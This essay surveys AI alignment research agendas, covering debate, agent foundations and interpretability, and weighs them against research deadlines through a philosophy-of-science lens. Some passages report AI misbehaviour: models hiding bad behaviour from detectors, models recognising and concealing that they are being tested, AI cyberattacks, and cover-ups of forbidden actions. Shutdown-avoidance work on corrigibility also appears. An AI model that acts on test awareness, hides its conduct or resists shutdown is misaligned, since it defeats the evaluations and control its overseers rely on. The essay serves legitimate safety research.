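Debate did well in some later experiments. In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (2024), Khan and colleagues asked human judges questions about stories they could not read, while AI debaters quoted from the text. The judges were right 88 per cent of the time, compared with 60 per cent without help. But a Google DeepMind study by Kenton and colleagues that year found mixed results when judges had the same information as the debaters. Debate therefore succeeded most clearly when the judge lacked a text, but obfuscated arguments are a problem even when the judge has all the information.

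Jonah Brown-Cohen, Irving and Georgios Piliouras proposed a fix in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (2025). One system, the prover, breaks its claim into smaller claims, and another, the estimator, gives each a probability of being true. The estimator no longer has to find the false one. The prover can then challenge a probability as too high or too low, but if it doesn't know where the mistake is either, it can't reliably say which probability is wrong.

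If the estimator gives each of a thousand independent steps a 99.9 per cent chance of being true, the chance that all of them are true is

0.999¹⁰⁰⁰ = 0.37

so the judge has no reason to accept the conclusion. Raising each step to 99.99 per cent would raise the total to 90 per cent. An argument this sensitive to small changes is unstable, and the new guarantee applies only when the honest side has a stable argument. In that case, the honest side can win with about as much computing as its opponent uses.

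In his earlier work on mathematics, *Proofs and Refutations*, Lakatos described mathematicians who protect a theorem by shrinking its scope until a counterexample falls outside it. He preferred to find the hidden assumption that the counterexample breaks and use it to improve the proof. This repair shrinks the scope with its stability condition, but it also adds content, because it changes the rules of debate and proves something the old rules could not guarantee.

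That makes it theoretical progress. The paper is a work of theory. Empirical progress would require training models under the old and new rules and finding that dishonest arguments win less often under the new ones. Researchers also need to know how many of the true claims that matter have stable arguments. Long mathematical proofs, for example, often depend on every step.

Debate had a serious anomaly for five years, but this did not make it a degenerating programme. Barnes and Christiano moved on to other work, while Irving kept working on debate at Google DeepMind and later at the UK's AI Security Institute. His persistence and the tools he and his co-authors borrowed from complexity theory and game theory both contributed directly to the repair.

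### Agent foundations after MIRI

Agent foundations is the attempt to describe mathematically how a reasoner should form beliefs and make decisions when it is part of the world it reasons about. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) in Berkeley, California, did the most to develop this agenda. Its researchers worried that people would build powerful AI without understanding it.

One result concerned uncertainty about mathematics. Ordinary probability theory assumes that a reasoner already knows everything that follows from its beliefs, so it gives no guidance to someone who has not yet worked out a calculation. In *Logical Induction* (2016), Scott Garrabrant and colleagues described a way to assign probabilities to unproved statements. The probabilities serve as prices in an imagined market, where traders buy and sell contracts that pay a dollar if a statement is true. They are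 good enough if no trader with an efficient strategy can make unlimited profits while risking only a limited loss. A reasoner using this method would learn to assign a probability of about 10 per cent to a distant digit of π being 7, if it had no quicker way to find out. The method is far too slow for practical use.

In another paper, *Corrigibility* (2015), Nate Soares and colleagues studied how to design an agent that lets people switch it off and does not try to cause or prevent this. They found that none of their proposals met all of their requirements.

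In 2017 MIRI started a separate engineering project, kept most of it secret, and announced in 2020 that the project had largely failed. In January 2024 its chief executive, Malo Bourgon, wrote that MIRI would put policy and public communication ahead of research, because its leaders thought alignment research was extremely unlikely to succeed in time. MIRI and its agent foundations team parted ways later that year.

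Others have continued the work independently or in small groups. Vanessa Kosoy studies the mathematics of agents that learn, and John Wentworth asks whether different minds would arrive at the same concepts. The philosopher Elliott Thornley returned to the shutdown problem and suggested giving agents no preference about when they are switched off. In 2024 he and colleagues trained simple agents in small grid worlds to behave this way, and the agents still pursued their goals effectively.

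This agenda is hard to judge by Lakatos's standards. A programme can degenerate by making no new predictions. MIRI's theorems predicted little about real AI systems, but nobody has refuted them. The agenda looks closer to dormant than degenerating, since its main employer dropped it over a judgement about the time available. Thornley's experiments modestly link the theory to systems that people can train.

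Outside help could come from machine learning, as it did for Thornley, or from AI systems that prove theorems. The theorem provers would help less if the main difficulty is deciding what to prove, as many in the field think.

### Research with a deadline

The historical recoveries took decades: about twenty years for kinetic theory, until Perrin's measurements, and sixty-seven for Copernicus's theory, until Galileo observed Venus. Google DeepMind's interpretability team wants its work to be useful within about ten years. It especially values results within two to five years, because it thinks artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with roughly the full range of human abilities, could arrive by then.

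Amodei, who now runs Anthropic, has called for interpretability to succeed before models become overwhelmingly powerful. In a 2025 essay he bet that it could reliably diagnose problems in advanced AI within five to ten years. He also thought AI as capable as a country of geniuses might arrive as early as 2026 or 2027.

To see how much a deadline matters, suppose that a stalled agenda has the same chance of recovering every year, and an even chance of having recovered after m years. Its chance of recovering within t years is then

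P = 1 − 2^(−t/m)

The table shows the result for a slow agenda (m = 20) and a faster one (m = 5). Both values are invented.

| Years before the result is needed | Slow agenda | Faster agenda |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 10% | 34% |
| 5 | 16% | 50% |
| 10 | 29% | 75% |
| 30 | 65% | 98% |

Struggling alignment agendas may recover faster than heliocentrism did. Debate was partially repaired after five years, and neurons returned to favour as a unit of analysis in interpretability after about three. Researchers can run an experiment on a neural network in hours, whereas the Copernicans had to wait for the invention of the telescope.

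The deadline is uncertain too. If it is equally likely to be five or thirty years away, the slow agenda has about a 40 per cent chance of recovering in time, and about four-fifths of that chance comes from the thirty-year case. Someone who works on a slow agenda is therefore mostly betting that advanced AI will take a long time.

The comparison with the history of science also fails in other ways. Molecules did not change while physicists argued about them, but the models that alignment researchers study are replaced every few months, and a method that works on one may not work on the next. A model may also adapt to the method, for example by learning to hide bad behaviour from a detector when developers train it until the detector stops finding any.

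An alignment method can also be useful without a correct theory behind it. Anthropic's tests of Claude Sonnet 4.5 found no misaligned behaviour, partly because the model could often tell it was being tested. Google DeepMind recounts that when researchers subtracted a direction associated with this awareness from the model's activations, the rate of misaligned behaviour rose to about 8 per cent. They found the direction by comparing activations on a single pair of prompts, with only a rough idea of what was happening inside the model.

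### The case for triage

Triage means giving up work that is unlikely to help in time and moving its people to work that is more likely to help. Google DeepMind's team argues for this in interpretability. It recommends starting with a problem that matters for safety, choosing a task that measures progress on it, and trying the simplest method first. It limits open-ended exploration to about two weeks, after which researchers should look for such a task. The team thinks it would have noticed the weaknesses of sparse autoencoders sooner if it had worked this way in 2024.

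Anthropic's interpretability team has moved in a similar direction. It used to aim mainly to fully understand how neural networks work, but now concentrates on research likely to help safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months (Lindsey, 2026, *Interpretability team priorities update*). One reason is that models are getting better at solving problems without writing out their reasoning. Claude Mythos 5.2 does this much better than earlier Claude models, so reading what a model writes may reveal less about what it is doing. The team also has to investigate real incidents, including cyberattacks by AI systems on real people and attempts to cover up forbidden actions.

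*Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) describes one of the newer tools. One network learns to describe activations in ordinary language, and another learns to reconstruct the activations from the description. Before Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6, the tool helped reveal cases in which the model believed it was being tested but did not say so. Lindsey reports that such tools are becoming the basis of monitors that Anthropic uses, though they are not yet reliable enough to be the main safeguard.

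*The pragmatic interpretability trap*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, objects that judging interpretability by such tasks will crowd out the search for understanding. It also warns that a network that describes activations can report thoughts the model never had. This worry is fair, and Anthropic's researchers checked their main cases with other methods for that reason. The objection to measuring usefulness is weaker, because researchers can test understanding too, for example by asking people to find a goal that others have hidden in a model.

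Google DeepMind and Anthropic responded to short timelines by choosing research that could help sooner. MIRI also made a kind of triage decision, but its leaders thought no alignment research was likely to be ready in time, and turned to persuading governments to stop the race to build more powerful AI. Short timelines can therefore justify leaving a slow agenda, but they don't determine what its researchers should do instead.

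### Keeping slow agendas alive

In *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability*, a member of OpenAI's interpretability team, writing in a personal capacity, argues for continuing to pursue a full understanding of neural networks. Methods that work for unknown reasons may fail without warning, and the most advanced AI will probably differ from today's models. The essay compares full understanding to a programmer's debugger, which can reveal several wrong assumptions at once, while simpler checks reveal them slowly.

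The essay also offers evidence of progress. In 2022 researchers explained a simple behaviour of a language model with a circuit of more than two dozen components called attention heads, which together have over 1,500 channels. OpenAI's newer method explains behaviours of roughly similar complexity with about half a dozen channels and neurons, but in small models that the researchers trained from scratch to be simple. According to the essay, the method should extend to existing models. Trying this would be a good test of whether the programme is progressing.

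One commenter replied that full human understanding of a model is probably impossible, because a model contains more detail than anyone could hold in mind, but still wanted the field to continue some work of this kind. Google DeepMind likewise calls ambitious interpretability "one bet among several" and does not want everyone to stop. The two sides mainly disagree about what the next researcher to join the field should do, and both views are compatible with a few people staying with each agenda.

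The UK's AI Security Institute has funded a varied portfolio. Its Alignment Project, launched in 2025 with £15 million and several partners, invites researchers from fields such as complexity theory, economics and cognitive science to work on alignment. Funding a varied portfolio doesn't require knowing which stalled agenda will recover, and it makes help from other fields more likely.

Agent foundations and the theory of debate cost little to continue because they mostly need a few people with time to think. Ambitious interpretability can cost more because training new models and sparse autoencoders takes a lot of computing, though some of its supporters want to start with models of only one or two layers.

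Another commenter on the OpenAI researcher's essay thinks an agenda is promising if it could produce useful results after ten years of effort with a lot of help from AI. If AI made research five times faster, five years would be equivalent to twenty-five at the current pace, and the slow agenda in the table would have a 58 per cent chance of recovering in that time instead of 16 per cent. But AI would probably also speed up the development of more powerful AI, which would bring the deadline closer.

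If AI systems will soon do much of the research, the few people who stay with a struggling agenda may find it more useful to write a clear record of its open problems, failed attempts and tests of success than to spend another year making slow progress on the problems themselves. Boltzmann similarly wrote his lectures so that later physicists would not have to rediscover his results.
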